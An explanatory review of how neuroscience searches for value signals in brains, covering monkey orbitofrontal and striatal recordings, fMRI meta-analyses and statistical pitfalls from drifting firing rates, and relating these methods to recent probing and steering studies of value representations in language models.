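# What neuroscience's search for value signals teaches about reading value estimates in AI systems

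## What is "value", and how do researchers look for it in a brain or a network?

Neuroeconomics combines methods from economics, psychology and neuroscience to study how people and animals make decisions. Kable (2025), in *Neuroeconomics*, dates the field's first societies, conferences and textbooks to the first decade of this century. Many mathematical models of choice assume that a decision-maker assigns each option a number, called its value, and chooses the option with the highest value. A central question in the field is whether anything in the brain corresponds to this number. Researchers have repeatedly found brain activity that rises and falls with it, but they still disagree about what that activity represents.

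In 2026 three groups looked for something similar inside large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou reported "value neurons", a name taken from neuroscience, in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues reported a "preference vector" in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, and Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey reported a "value axis" in *The Value Axis*. These groups did not all measure the same quantity. Much of the confusion in this literature arises because "value" has at least five meanings.

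### Five meanings of one word

A **reward** is the benefit of a single outcome, such as a drop of juice or a point for a correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from rewards, a reward function assigns a number to each action an agent takes in each situation.

**State value** is the total future reward an agent can expect from a situation, and it depends on how the agent behaves. The rule or set of probabilities by which the agent picks its actions is its policy, written π. To add up the future, researchers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The sum from time t onward is the return:

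$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The state value is the average return over everything that might happen from state s under that policy:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 when it is 15 steps away and 0.84 when it is 17 steps away.

**Action value** is the same average with the next action fixed. It is the total future reward to expect after taking action a now and following the policy from then on:

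$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$$

A small invented game shows how immediate reward, action value and state value differ. Going left gives a reward of 1 at once and ends the game. Going right gives no reward now and a reward of 2 on the next step. With γ at 0.9, the action value of left is 1 and that of right is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The state value at the start is 1.4 for an agent that tosses a coin to choose and 1.8 for one that always goes right.

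**Subjective value** is how much an option is worth to a particular chooser. Here there is usually no reward function to consult. Kable's example is a choice between $20 now and $40 in 90 days. Someone who takes the $20 has shown that, for them, the later $40 is worth less. Subjective value folds the size of a reward together with its probability, its delay and the effort it costs, and in the glossary of Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, it has to be revealed through what the chooser does. (Neuroeconomists sometimes use "action value" in a narrower sense, for the benefit of an option minus the effort of getting it.)

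**Moral values**, such as honesty or fairness, are principles and not amounts of anything. Research on value signals leaves them aside.

### From values to choices, and back

An agent that always took the best option would be easy to model, but people and animals are less consistent than that. The usual remedy is the softmax rule, which turns action values into choice probabilities:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(b)}}$$

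The sum runs over all available actions. Wilson and Collins (2019) explain in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* that the "inverse temperature" β sets how random the choices are. In the left-or-right game, the agent goes right 50% of the time when β = 0, 69% when β = 1 and 98% when β = 5. Economists arrived at the same formula, which they call the logit model, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the two as the same.

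What makes the rule so useful is that it also runs in reverse. For two options,

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{left})} = \beta\,[Q(\text{right}) - Q(\text{left})]$$

An observer who doesn't know the payoffs, but sees the agent go right 69% of the time, can compute ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.8 and conclude that right is worth more to the agent. Researchers estimate subjective value in essentially this way. The observer can recover only the difference between values, not their absolute level. Choices alone also can't separate the values from β, because doubling every value and halving β would produce identical behaviour.

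Values also have to come from somewhere, and in most learning models they come from errors. A reward prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected. If an agent expects 0.5 and receives 1, the error is +0.5. If it receives nothing, the error is −0.5. The agent then moves its estimate by a fraction of the error, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.55 in the first case and falls to 0.45 in the second. News counts as well as reward, so the general form is

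$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.5, and then a light comes on that makes the reward of 1 certain. Ignoring discounting, the prediction error of +0.5 occurs at the light, and the reward produces no error when it arrives. Kable notes that much research has examined how closely the responses of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, resemble this error.

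### The search in the brain

Research on value signals repeatedly discusses three brain regions. The orbitofrontal cortex lies at the base of the frontal lobe, behind the eyes. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is next to it, at the midline, and Stott and Redish warn that some papers use the two names for the same region. The striatum lies deep in the brain, and its lower part, the ventral striatum, receives dense input from the dopamine system.

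Researchers record from these regions mainly in two ways. In animals, they use fine electrodes to pick up the electrical spikes of single neurons and measure how fast each neuron fires. In humans, they mainly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. fMRI is much less precise. One voxel, the smallest volume in the image, covers about a cubic millimetre. According to *Gene transcription profiles associated with inter-modular hubs and connection distance*, that volume contains one to two million neurons and other cells. The blood response also lags the neural activity by a few seconds, according to *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity*.

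Whichever recording they use, researchers need a value for every trial before they can look for it. Rangel and Clithero's *The Computation of Stimulus Values in Simple Choice* describes ways to get these values. Researchers can ask people how much they would like each item, or have them bid for it in an auction whose rules reward honest bids. Both methods take extra time and assume that tastes stay the same throughout the experiment. Researchers can also fit a choice model to the decisions themselves, which needs no extra data but sometimes gives imprecise estimates.

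The next step is a regression. The researcher takes the activity of a neuron or voxel on each trial and asks how well a multiple of the estimated value accounts for it:

$$\text{activity}_t = b \times \text{value}_t + \text{noise}_t$$

If b differs reliably from zero, the activity correlates with value. In learning experiments, the values change from trial to trial, so the procedure has one more stage, which Wilson and Niv (2015) describe in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?* The researcher fits a learning model to each person's choices, runs the fitted model to produce a value and a prediction error for every trial, then regresses brain activity on those two series.

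A decoder works in the opposite direction and predicts value from activity. *Largely Intact But Less Reliable and Distributed Neural Representations of Subjective Value*, a study of opioid addiction, used a typical procedure. The researchers labelled each trial as high or low in value, using a model fitted to each participant's tolerance for risk and ambiguity. They trained a classifier on the voxel patterns from three of four scanner runs, tested it on the fourth, and rotated the runs. Testing on unseen data guards against a classifier that has merely memorised its examples. A decoder can also find a pattern spread thinly over many voxels, none of which would stand out in a regression. This sensitivity is also a weakness, because the decoder will exploit any difference between high-value and low-value trials, including ones unrelated to value.

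### The search in a language model

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens. For each token, the network keeps a list of several thousand numbers, the residual stream. Each layer takes this list as input and adds to the numbers in it. Researchers study these numbers, called activations, in place of firing rates. Xu and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single position in the list.

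The decoder's counterpart is the probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from the activations. The simplest kind is linear:

$$\hat{\mu} = w \cdot x + b$$

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, and μ̂ is the prediction. Gilg and colleagues followed nearly every step of the neuroeconomic method. They offered a model two tasks at a time and recorded which one it carried out. They then assigned each task a utility, using the set of numbers that made the observed choices most probable. Next, they trained a linear probe on 4,000 tasks to predict the utilities from the residual stream. On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B. The preference vector is the list of weights w, and it predicts subjective value.

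Xu and colleagues looked for state value. They gave models problems with checkable answers and set the reward at 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value of a half-finished solution is then the probability that the model will reach the correct answer from there. They trained a small nonlinear probe to predict this value, then removed the probe's input positions, least important first. The probe kept most of its accuracy with less than 1% of the positions left, and those remaining positions are the value neurons.

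Jiang and colleagues also define value as the chance that the current course will succeed, but they did not fit a probe. They built 300 conversations in which a model guesses at a hidden criterion for rewriting a paragraph, such as "include a dash", and gets +1 or −1 in reply. In the first paragraph written after the model had found the criterion, they averaged the activations after the point where the text met the criterion and subtracted the average before that point. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, called the value axis.

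Probes and directions of this kind only read the network. To see whether a direction matters for what the network does, researchers interfere with it. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction v to the activations h while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Qwen3-8B backtracked more often on mathematics problems when Jiang and colleagues steered it toward low value, and less often when they steered it toward high value. In ablation, researchers remove a unit or a direction and see what the network does worse without it. When Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero, accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to 37% or lower, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of random neurons changed accuracy by at most two percentage points. This comparison is essential because damage to a network can hurt its performance for many reasons.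 The rough equivalents in neuroscience, electrical stimulation and lesions, are far less precise.

### Value as an inferred quantity

Researchers observe choices, ratings or bids and compute a subjective value that would explain them, without observing the value itself. Anything else that influences this behaviour, or is influenced by it, is therefore likely to correlate with the computed value too.

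Wilson and Collins describe a model of habit in which an agent keeps no values and only tracks how often it has recently picked each option. It then picks by the softmax rule, with these frequencies in place of values. If an ordinary value learner plays two slot machines that pay out 20% and 80% of the time, it will soon favour the better machine, so its record of past choices will come to resemble its values. A neuron that tracked only that record would look like a value neuron. The upcoming choice creates a similar problem, because the softmax rule ties the probability of an action directly to its value. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* raises this objection to some well-known findings.

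Regression gives little protection against choosing the wrong variable. Wilson and Niv worked out what happens when a researcher regresses on a series other than the true signal. If both series are scaled to the same variance, the estimated coefficient equals the true one multiplied by the correlation between them, so a wrong variable that correlates at 0.9 with the right one will yield 90% of the effect. In two existing fMRI data sets, even gross errors in the learning rate barely changed the results. This robustness helps researchers find where in the brain a signal is, but makes it harder to tell what the signal represents.

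Rangel and Clithero don't accept a correlation with value as enough evidence that a signal encodes value. They ask for controls that rule out prediction errors, attention, arousal and preparation to move. More fundamentally, some researchers question whether the brain puts all options on a single scale, a "common currency", and some question whether it maximises value at all.

The same problem arises in language models. A probe that predicts which tasks a model will choose might be detecting only the topic of each task. Gilg and colleagues tested for this by training a second probe on a separate network that encodes only what a text is about. Their preference probe predicted choices better than the second probe did, so topic alone is unlikely to explain its performance, but other explanations remain possible.

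### What a network adds

Researchers can study networks in ways they can't study brains. They can read every activation at every token, while an electrode samples a few cells and a scanner averages over millions. They can also return a network to exactly the same state as often as needed, which isn't possible with a monkey because each choice leaves it more experienced and less thirsty. Xu and colleagues used this repeatability to estimate value directly, by having a model finish the same half-written solution many times and counting how often the result was correct.

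That count depends on a third advantage, a known reward. When the reward function is explicit, researchers can measure state value instead of guessing it from behaviour. Some reinforcement-learning agents also have a separate output trained to estimate the expected return, so researchers can compare what they find inside the network with that estimate.

How much this helps depends on which kind of value is in question. Gilg and colleagues' preference vector has no reward function to check against, and researchers infer the utilities from choices, as they do for a monkey or a shopper. State value has a well-defined target, but the probe may predict it from something other than value. For example, a probe that had learned to recognise easy questions would predict correct answers quite well. Xu and colleagues tried to limit this problem by training their probe to make each step's prediction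 agree with the next step's, instead of only matching the final result.

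## What evidence suggested that the brain encodes subjective value?

The founding experiments inferred values from monkeys' choices and then looked for single neurons that followed them.

### Pricing one juice in drops of another

In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad ran the experiment that most later work on the orbitofrontal cortex builds on. A monkey fixed its eyes on the centre of a screen, and two offers appeared, one on each side. Each offer was a certain number of drops of one kind of juice. After a delay of one to two seconds, the monkey looked towards the offer it wanted, and it received the juice 0.75 seconds later. The amounts and the side each juice appeared on changed from trial to trial.

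The design makes the monkey trade quality against quantity. In one session that Padoa-Schioppa (2010) describes in *Choices, Values and Neurons*, drink A was water and drink B was a low-sugar Kool-Aid. Drop for drop, the monkey preferred the water. As the amount of B on offer grew, it switched, and the share of B choices rose along an S-shaped curve. The softmax rule gives a curve of this kind:

$$P(B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (n_B - \rho\, n_A)}}$$

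Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of drops on offer, and ρ is the exchange rate between the drinks. When n_B = ρ n_A, the monkey is indifferent and chooses each side half the time. In this session, the curve crossed 50% at 4.1 drops of B to one of A. If value grows in proportion to the number of drops, one drop of water (A) was worth 4.1 drops of Kool-Aid (B). This rate holds only for that monkey, pair of drinks and session.

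The exchange rate lets us express the value of every offer on one scale. The table shows some of these values in units of one drop of B.

| Offer | Value of the A offer | Value of the B offer | Usual choice | Chosen value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 B or 2 A | 8.2 | 1 | A | 8.2 |
| 1 B or 1 A | 4.1 | 1 | A | 4.1 |
| 3 B or 1 A | 4.1 | 3 | A | 4.1 |
| 6 B or 1 A | 4.1 | 6 | B | 6 |
| 10 B or 1 A | 4.1 | 10 | B | 10 |

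Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found neurons whose firing matched different columns of the table. Offer value cells followed the value of one of the two juices, regardless of which one the monkey chose. Chosen value cells followed the last column, so they fired at the same rate for the second and third offers and at a different rate towards either end of the table. Chosen juice cells, which the early papers call taste cells, fired at one rate when the monkey chose A and another when it chose B, regardless of the amount. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011) report in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* that these three variables explained the population's activity significantly better than many others the experimenters tried, including the total value of the two offers and the difference between them. The cells' firing did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or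 the right, or on which way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it.

The two kinds of value signal were about equally common. In a larger data set from 2009, Padoa-Schioppa counted 937 offer value responses and 817 chosen value responses. A response is the activity of one cell in one time window of the trial, so one cell can contribute several responses. Firing rose with value in some cells and fell in others.

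Chosen value cells allow a stricter test than a correlation. The researcher measures how much each extra drop changes the cell's firing rate on trials where the monkey chose A, then does the same for B. If the cell tracks value, the ratio of the two slopes should equal the exchange rate implied by the monkey's choices. In one cell, the choices gave a rate of 3.2 and the slopes gave 3.0 ± 1.4. That margin is wide, but Padoa-Schioppa also compared the two rates across all 817 chosen value responses. The test is strong because the exchange rate depends on this monkey's preferences and is not set by the liquids themselves.

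This evidence is less convincing for offer value cells. A cell that tracks the value of B fires faster when there are more drops of B, but so would a cell that registered only the quantity of B.

Two further properties bear on how to read these cells. In 2008 Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded 557 neurons while monkeys chose among three juices, two at a time. If each juice has one value, the exchange rates should multiply:

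$$n_{AB} \times n_{BC} = n_{AC}$$

If a drop of A is worth 2 drops of B, and a drop of B is worth 1.5 drops of C, a drop of A should be worth 3 drops of C. Consistent with this, a cell that tracked the value of C did so in the same way whether the alternative was A or B. Values that don't depend on the alternative can't produce circular preferences, in which an animal picks A over B, B over C and C over A.

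The cells did adjust to the range of values on offer, however. Padoa-Schioppa summarises their firing as

$$\text{firing rate} = c_0 + \Delta \times \frac{V}{\Delta V}$$

where V is the value, ΔV is the range of values in the session, c₀ is a baseline and Δ is the span of firing rates that the cell uses. When values run from 0 to 2, one extra unit moves the firing rate five times as far as when they run from 0 to 10. A firing rate on its own therefore doesn't reveal how much an offer is worth. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that part of the adjustment happens from one trial to the next, but that the whole of it seems to need at least 10 to 20 trials.

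### Risk, delay and a look at another monkey

To find out whether offer value cells track subjective value or only quantity, an experimenter has to vary something that different animals weigh differently, such as risk. A certain drop of juice and a 50% chance of two drops both average one drop, but a monkey that likes to gamble will prefer the second offer, so that offer has a higher subjective value for that monkey.

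Raghuraman and Padoa-Schioppa (2014), in *Integration of Multiple Determinants in the Neuronal Computation of Economic Values*, recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys chose between offers that differed in type of juice, amount and probability. Offer value cells and chosen value cells both combined amount with probability, and their activity reflected the monkeys' own attitude to risk, which would not happen if the cells encoded only the amount of juice or only the average payout.

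The evidence is weaker in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, closer to the midline. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* reports on trials in which a safe and a risky option had the same expected payout. If neurons in this area encoded subjective value, their firing on those trials should have varied with each monkey's taste for risk. The correlation was only slight, but it had opposite signs in cells that preferred high-value gambles and cells that preferred high-value safe options, as expected if the cells encoded subjective value.

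Other groups varied factors such as delay and effort. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe work by Roesch and Olson in which more juice and a longer wait changed the activity of orbitofrontal neurons in opposite directions, as expected if both contribute to a single value. Wallis and colleagues found neurons whose activity reflected the trade-off between juice and delay, and between juice and physical effort. In an experiment by Watson and Platt, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and orbitofrontal activity matched how much juice they were willing to give up.

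Studies in rats have not found the same result. Different groups of cells in the rat orbitofrontal cortex respond to the amount of food and to the delay before it, and the cells are sensitive to location. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai suggest that the region may not correspond well between rodents and primates, or that the tasks differed too much.

### Following a single decision

All these findings come from averages over many trials, which can't show what happens while an animal is deciding. Rich and Wallis (2016), in *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex*, used a decoder to follow individual choices.

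Rich and Wallis first taught monkeys to associate each picture in a set with one of four levels of value. On some trials only one picture appeared, so the monkey had nothing to decide, and any value its brain represented was presumably that picture's. They used these trials to train a classifier to identify a picture's value level from the activity of many orbitofrontal neurons recorded together.

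Rich and Wallis then applied the classifier, without retraining it, to trials on which the monkey chose between two pictures. At each moment, it gave a probability for each of the four levels. Suppose the pictures on the screen have levels 2 and 4. Levels 1 and 3 then show how often the classifier picks a level by mistake, because no picture on the screen has those levels. They found that the readout went back and forth between the levels of the two pictures within a single choice. Decisions were quick when the level of the picture that the monkey eventually chose dominated the readout, and slow when the readout kept returning to the level of the other picture.

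These jumps are better evidence of a value signal than a classifier's accuracy alone. On single-picture trials, a monkey is probably more alert when the picture signals more juice, and a classifier could learn to detect alertness instead of value. But alertness is a general state, and it is hard to see why it would jump between exactly the two levels on offer during a single decision. Shifts of attention from one picture to the other could still cause the jumps, but even then the classifier would have to be detecting something value-like about the attended picture.

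### Where does the value stop and the choice begin?

The strongest claims about the orbitofrontal cortex concern its function, not just its correlation with value. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai propose that the region's primary function is to compute the identity and subjective value of goods, and that it does this whenever a good matters to behaviour, even if there is no choice to make. Padoa-Schioppa also hypothesizes that the region compares these values. Experiments that interfere with the region help test this hypothesis. For example, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak electrical stimulation disrupted the comparison but left the values of the offers unchanged.

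Rolls (2025), in *The Orbitofrontal Cortex*, also argues that the region represents reward value, but draws the boundaries differently. Rolls divides the primate brain into tiers. In the first, sensory areas represent what a stimulus is, such as a taste or an object, regardless of whether it is rewarding. In the second, the orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala, a nearby structure involved in emotion, represent how rewarding it is. Later areas use this value to learn actions and make decisions. According to Rolls, the orbitofrontal cortex represents value on a continuous scale, and the choice is made later, in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

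Some of the evidence comes from satiety. When a monkey eats a food until it is full, the food tastes the same but is no longer worth working for. Neurons in the first tier still respond to it almost as before, while responses in the second tier fall to zero. Some orbitofrontal neurons that respond to sights or smells can also reverse their responses in a single trial when the experimenter swaps which stimulus leads to a reward. Both results separate the value of a stimulus from its physical properties without fitting a model to choices.

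Rolls adds the reservation that the orbitofrontal cortex represents each specific reward on the same scale as the others but "with no conversion to a common currency", contrary to the usual economic picture. A neuron might respond to the value of a taste without encoding it in a form interchangeable with the value of money.

### Delayed money and human brain scans

Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*, pointed out that most earlier scanning studies had related brain activity to objective quantities, such as the size of a reward or the delay before it, although preferences are subjective. They had people choose between $20 now and a larger sum later, varying the larger sum and the delay.

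A person's choices show how steeply delay reduces value for them. A common formula is hyperbolic discounting:

$$SV = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

A is the amount, D is the delay in days, and k is the person's discount rate. An offer of $40 in 90 days is worth about $21 now to a patient person with k = 0.01, who will wait for it. It is worth about $11 now to an impatient person with k = 0.03, who will take the $20 instead. A brain region that tracks dollars or days should respond to this offer the same way in both people, while one that tracks subjective value should respond more in the patient person, relative to its responses to the other offers each person sees.

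Kable and Glimcher found that activity tracked subjective value in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the back of the brain's midline. They also estimated each person's discount rate from brain activity alone, and it matched the rate estimated from that person's choices. This comparison is the human counterpart of the exchange-rate test in chosen value cells, and the match makes the signal hard to explain as a response to the amount or the delay alone.

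A single scanning study is weak evidence about location, because it tests many thousands of voxels on a few people. In *The valuation system*, Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013) pooled 206 studies, with a median of 17 participants per study and 3,857 in total. For each point in the brain, they calculated the share of studies that reported a peak of activity within 10 millimetres. They then scattered the peaks at random, thousands of times, to see how much clustering would occur by chance. They excluded studies that had inferred the value of something from the brain's response to it, because including them would have made the argument circular.

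Of the 206 studies, 200 reported activity that rose with value. The peaks of this activity clustered most in the striatum, where up to 42% of these studies had a peak near the same point, and in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where up to 23.5% did. A smaller cluster appeared in the posterior cingulate cortex. In the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, activity rose with value both when people were deciding and when they received the outcome, and did so for both money and rewards such as food and drink. Bartra and colleagues call these two regions a "valuation system".

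Only 112 of the 200 studies had a peak anywhere in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, though with so few participants per study, many of the other 88 could have missed a real effect. Seventy-seven studies reported activity that fell as value rose. Their peaks clustered in the anterior insula, a fold of cortex at the side of the brain, and in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, higher up on the midline. Most of these areas also had clusters of peaks where activity rose with value, which suggested to Bartra and colleagues that the areas respond to how extreme an outcome is.

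The meta-analysis also defined value loosely. It began with a search for papers on "fMRI" and "reward", and many of the tasks involved no choice. Brain activity when someone wins money may reflect pleasure, surprise or attention as well as value. A later meta-analysis, *Economic value in the Brain*, included only studies that used an auction to measure willingness to pay. In this auction, participants bid on an item, and then a price is drawn at random. Anyone who bid at least that price buys the item at the drawn price, so participants gain nothing by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them. Only 24 studies with 731 participants qualified. Activity still rose with willingness to pay in the ventral striatum on both sides of the brain and in lateral parts of the right frontal lobe.

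The human and monkey results don't match exactly. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai note that human scans often place the value signal nearer the midline than monkey recordings do, and that the two areas have quite different connections. The mismatch could come from anatomy, from the monkeys' long training, or from the scanner, which picks up the central orbitofrontal cortex poorly. Some of the midline signal could also reflect bodily responses that accompany value, such as a change in heart rate, rather than value itself.

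### Action values in the striatum

The orbitofrontal cells track the value of goods, but an agent in reinforcement learning needs the value of actions. Samejima, Ueda and colleagues (2005), in *Representation of Action-Specific Reward Values in the Striatum*, looked for signals of action value in two macaques. Each monkey held a handle in the centre for one second, then turned it left or right. Each turn produced either a large reward of 0.2 ml of water or a small one of 0.07 ml. The chance of the large reward for each direction stayed fixed for a block of 30 to 150 trials and then changed, so the monkeys had to learn the better side by trial and error.

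The blocks separated value from choice. In a "90-50" block, a left turn produced the large reward 90% of the time and a right turn 50%. In a "50-10" block, the probabilities were 50% and 10%. The monkey should prefer left in both, but if the large reward counts as 1 and the small one as 0, the action value of left falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Between a 90-50 and a 10-50 block, the preference reverses while the action value of right stays at 0.5.

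One neuron fired more during the one-second delay in 90-50 blocks than in 10-50 blocks. This difference could have reflected either the value of turning left or the intention to turn left. But the neuron's firing did not differ reliably between 50-10 and 50-90 blocks, where the preferred turn also reversed but the value of turning left stayed at 0.5. Samejima and colleagues concluded that the neuron encoded the value of turning left rather than the turn itself.

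Samejima and colleagues recorded 504 neurons and analysed the 142 that responded to the task and were active enough during the delay. A regression on both action values identified 24 cells that varied only with the value of left and 31 that varied only with the value of right, for a total of 55, or 39% of the 142. Twelve of the 55 also varied with the chosen turn or the speed of the movement, which leaves 43, or 30%. The researchers describe these 43 as "more than one-third", which is too high. The 43 are about 9% of all the neurons recorded. Another 16 cells varied with the difference between the two action values, and one varied with value regardless of the action.

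The result matched the theory of the time very well, because it supplied the action values that dopamine's prediction errors would update. Samejima and colleagues fitted a learning model to the monkeys' choices. The model's action values predicted the next choice, and the firing of some neurons tracked those values from trial to trial. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* later disputed the statistics used to count such neurons.

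### The form of the evidence

In each of these experiments, neural activity covaries with a value that researchers inferred or set within one task. The tasks are narrow and involve choosing between two juices, two handle turns, or money at different delays. Some of the tests are much harder to pass by accident than others. Finding the same exchange rate or discount rate in separate measurements of choices and neural activity narrows the possible explanations more than finding a slope that differs from zero. The satiety experiments are also stronger tests because they change the food's worth while the food stays the same. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai hold that proving a signal encodes subjective value requires a task in which the subject trades one feature of the options against another. Many of the studies in the meta-analysis by Bartra and colleagues do not meet that standard. Neither does the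 handle task in the striatum, which varied only the probability of a large reward. The case for action values there rests on how many neurons passed a significance test.

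## Could the match between activity and value be a statistical accident?

The usual significance test for action-value neurons assumes that trials are independent, which is false in a learning experiment. Each reward changes an estimated value only a little, so the value is nearly the same from one trial to the next. Firing rates also drift, often for reasons unrelated to the task, such as the animal getting tired or the electrode shifting slightly in the tissue.

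### Why slow series correlate

When a neuron's firing rate and an action's value both change slowly, a session has time for only a few rises and falls in each. Suppose that, by chance, a neuron fires faster and faster over the first hundred trials while the value of turning left climbs. The two agree on a hundred trials, but only one coincidence has occurred, because each series resembles its own recent past. This resemblance is called autocorrelation. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols explain in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* that it biases the standard error and reduces the effective degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent observations.

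A standard approximation gives the size of the reduction:

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx N\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

Here a and b are the fractions of each series' previous value that carry over to the next trial, where fresh noise is added. If both are 0.9, then 200 trials give only about as much information about the correlation as 21 independent trials would. A researcher who treats all 200 as independent will call any correlation beyond about ±0.14 significant at the 5% level, and about half of all pairs of such series will have a correlation that large even though they are unrelated.

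Collecting more trials doesn't solve the problem. The significance threshold and the spread of accidental correlations both shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so the spread stays about three times as wide as the test assumes. With 2,000 trials, half of the unrelated pairs will still pass the test. The problem is worse for a random walk, a series that wanders with no tendency to return. As the session gets longer, the threshold shrinks but the accidental correlations don't, because the series has time to wander further. The share of false positives therefore rises. *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) compares ways of guarding against such accidents.

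### Simulated neurons with nothing to encode

In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (2018), Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein measured how far drift could mislead the search for action values. They simulated an agent that chose repeatedly between two actions. The agent learned action values from prediction errors, with a learning rate of 0.1, and chose by the softmax rule. Each session had four blocks in random order, with reward probabilities of 10% and 50%, 90% and 50%, 50% and 90%, or 50% and 10%, the same pairs as in the monkeys' handle task. A block ended once the agent had chosen the better action more than 14 times in 20 trials, and sessions averaged 174 trials.

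The researchers then simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing did follow one of the two action values. As an experimenter would, they estimated the values from the agent's choices and rewards and regressed each neuron's spike counts on both. They counted a neuron as an action-value neuron if exactly one of the two coefficients was significant at the 5% level. Only 42% of the neurons qualified, mainly because the spike count on a single trial is a noisy measure of a neuron's underlying firing rate.

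For comparison, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated 20,000 neurons that encoded nothing. Each started at 2.5 spikes per second, and its rate took a small random step on every trial, typically of 0.1 spikes per second. Over a session of 174 trials, these steps add up to a drift of about 1.3 spikes per second. The researchers paired these neurons at random with the agent's sessions, and again 42% qualified as action-value neurons. With two tests at the 5% level, slightly less than 10% should qualify by chance, which is what happened when the researchers set the drift to zero.

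Real neurons don't follow an exact random walk, so the researchers repeated the analysis with recordings from other laboratories' experiments, which they matched to the simulated agent's values. Among 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex, 36% qualified as action-value neurons. So did 23% of 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, which could not have been valuing anything. The third set came from rats doing a choice task, and was recorded in the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the ventral striatum, and the ventral pallidum, which receives input from it. In this set 43% qualified, although the simulation had nothing to do with those rats. Published studies had reported that 10% to 40% of neurons were action-value neurons.

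Doubling the number of blocks did not lower the share of false positives. Two remedies from earlier studies also failed. One shuffled the spike counts within each block, and the other added the spikes from previous trials to the regression.

### Comparing a neuron with the wrong session

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed two tests that do work. The first assumes that a real action-value neuron should match the values from its own session better than those from another session. The researcher regresses the neuron's spikes on its own session's values, then on the values from every other session. Values from other sessions drift in much the same way but can't have affected the neuron, so these regressions show how good a match drift can produce by itself. The neuron passes only if its own session gives a stronger result than 95% of the others.

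The second proposal changes the experiment so that reward probabilities jump from trial to trial, which a slowly drifting neuron can't follow. Four colours each signal a different pair of reward probabilities, and the colours appear in random order. Once the agent has learned the colours, the researcher regresses the spikes on the true reward probabilities. The regression must not use values estimated from behaviour, because those build up gradually and reintroduce the drift.

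| Test | Simulated neurons that follow an action value | Simulated neurons that drift at random |
|---|---|---|
| Standard regression | 42% | 42% |
| Comparison with other sessions | 29% | about 10% |
| Randomly mixed trials | 59% | 8.5% |

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied the first test to the recordings from the nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum, this time using values from the rats' own sessions. With standard regression and a stricter threshold of 1%, 32% of the neurons appeared to encode an action value. After the comparison with other sessions, only 3.6% did, and chance alone would produce about 2%. The comparison also rejects some real value neurons, but it rejected about a third of them in the simulation, compared with almost nine-tenths of the apparent value neurons here. The researchers concluded that nobody had yet shown that striatal neurons encode action values, but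 they did not claim that such neurons don't exist.

### The reply

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, responded by reanalysing their own earlier recordings. Most came from 27 rats that chose between the two arms of a maze for water, in blocks of about 40 trials. The researchers applied four tests:

- **Session permutation** is the comparison with other sessions, here 382 of them.
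- **The pseudosession method** replaces the other sessions with simulated ones. A learning model fitted to the same rat "plays" the task 500 times, and its values serve as the comparison.
- **Fourier phase randomisation** creates false neurons instead of false values. It breaks a neuron's spike series down into waves of different frequencies, keeps the strength of each wave and scrambles their timing. The resulting series drifts as much as the original, but at the wrong moments.
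- **Amplitude-adjusted Fourier transformation** does the same and also preserves the original distribution of spike counts.

They first tried these tests on simulated neurons that encoded nothing and drifted about as much from one trial to the next as the real ones. Standard regression classed just over 10% of them as action-value neurons, where 5% would be expected by chance. All four tests brought the share down to about 5%. Drift doubled the false positives in this simulation but had more than quadrupled them in the 2018 random walks, because its effect depends on how strong it is.

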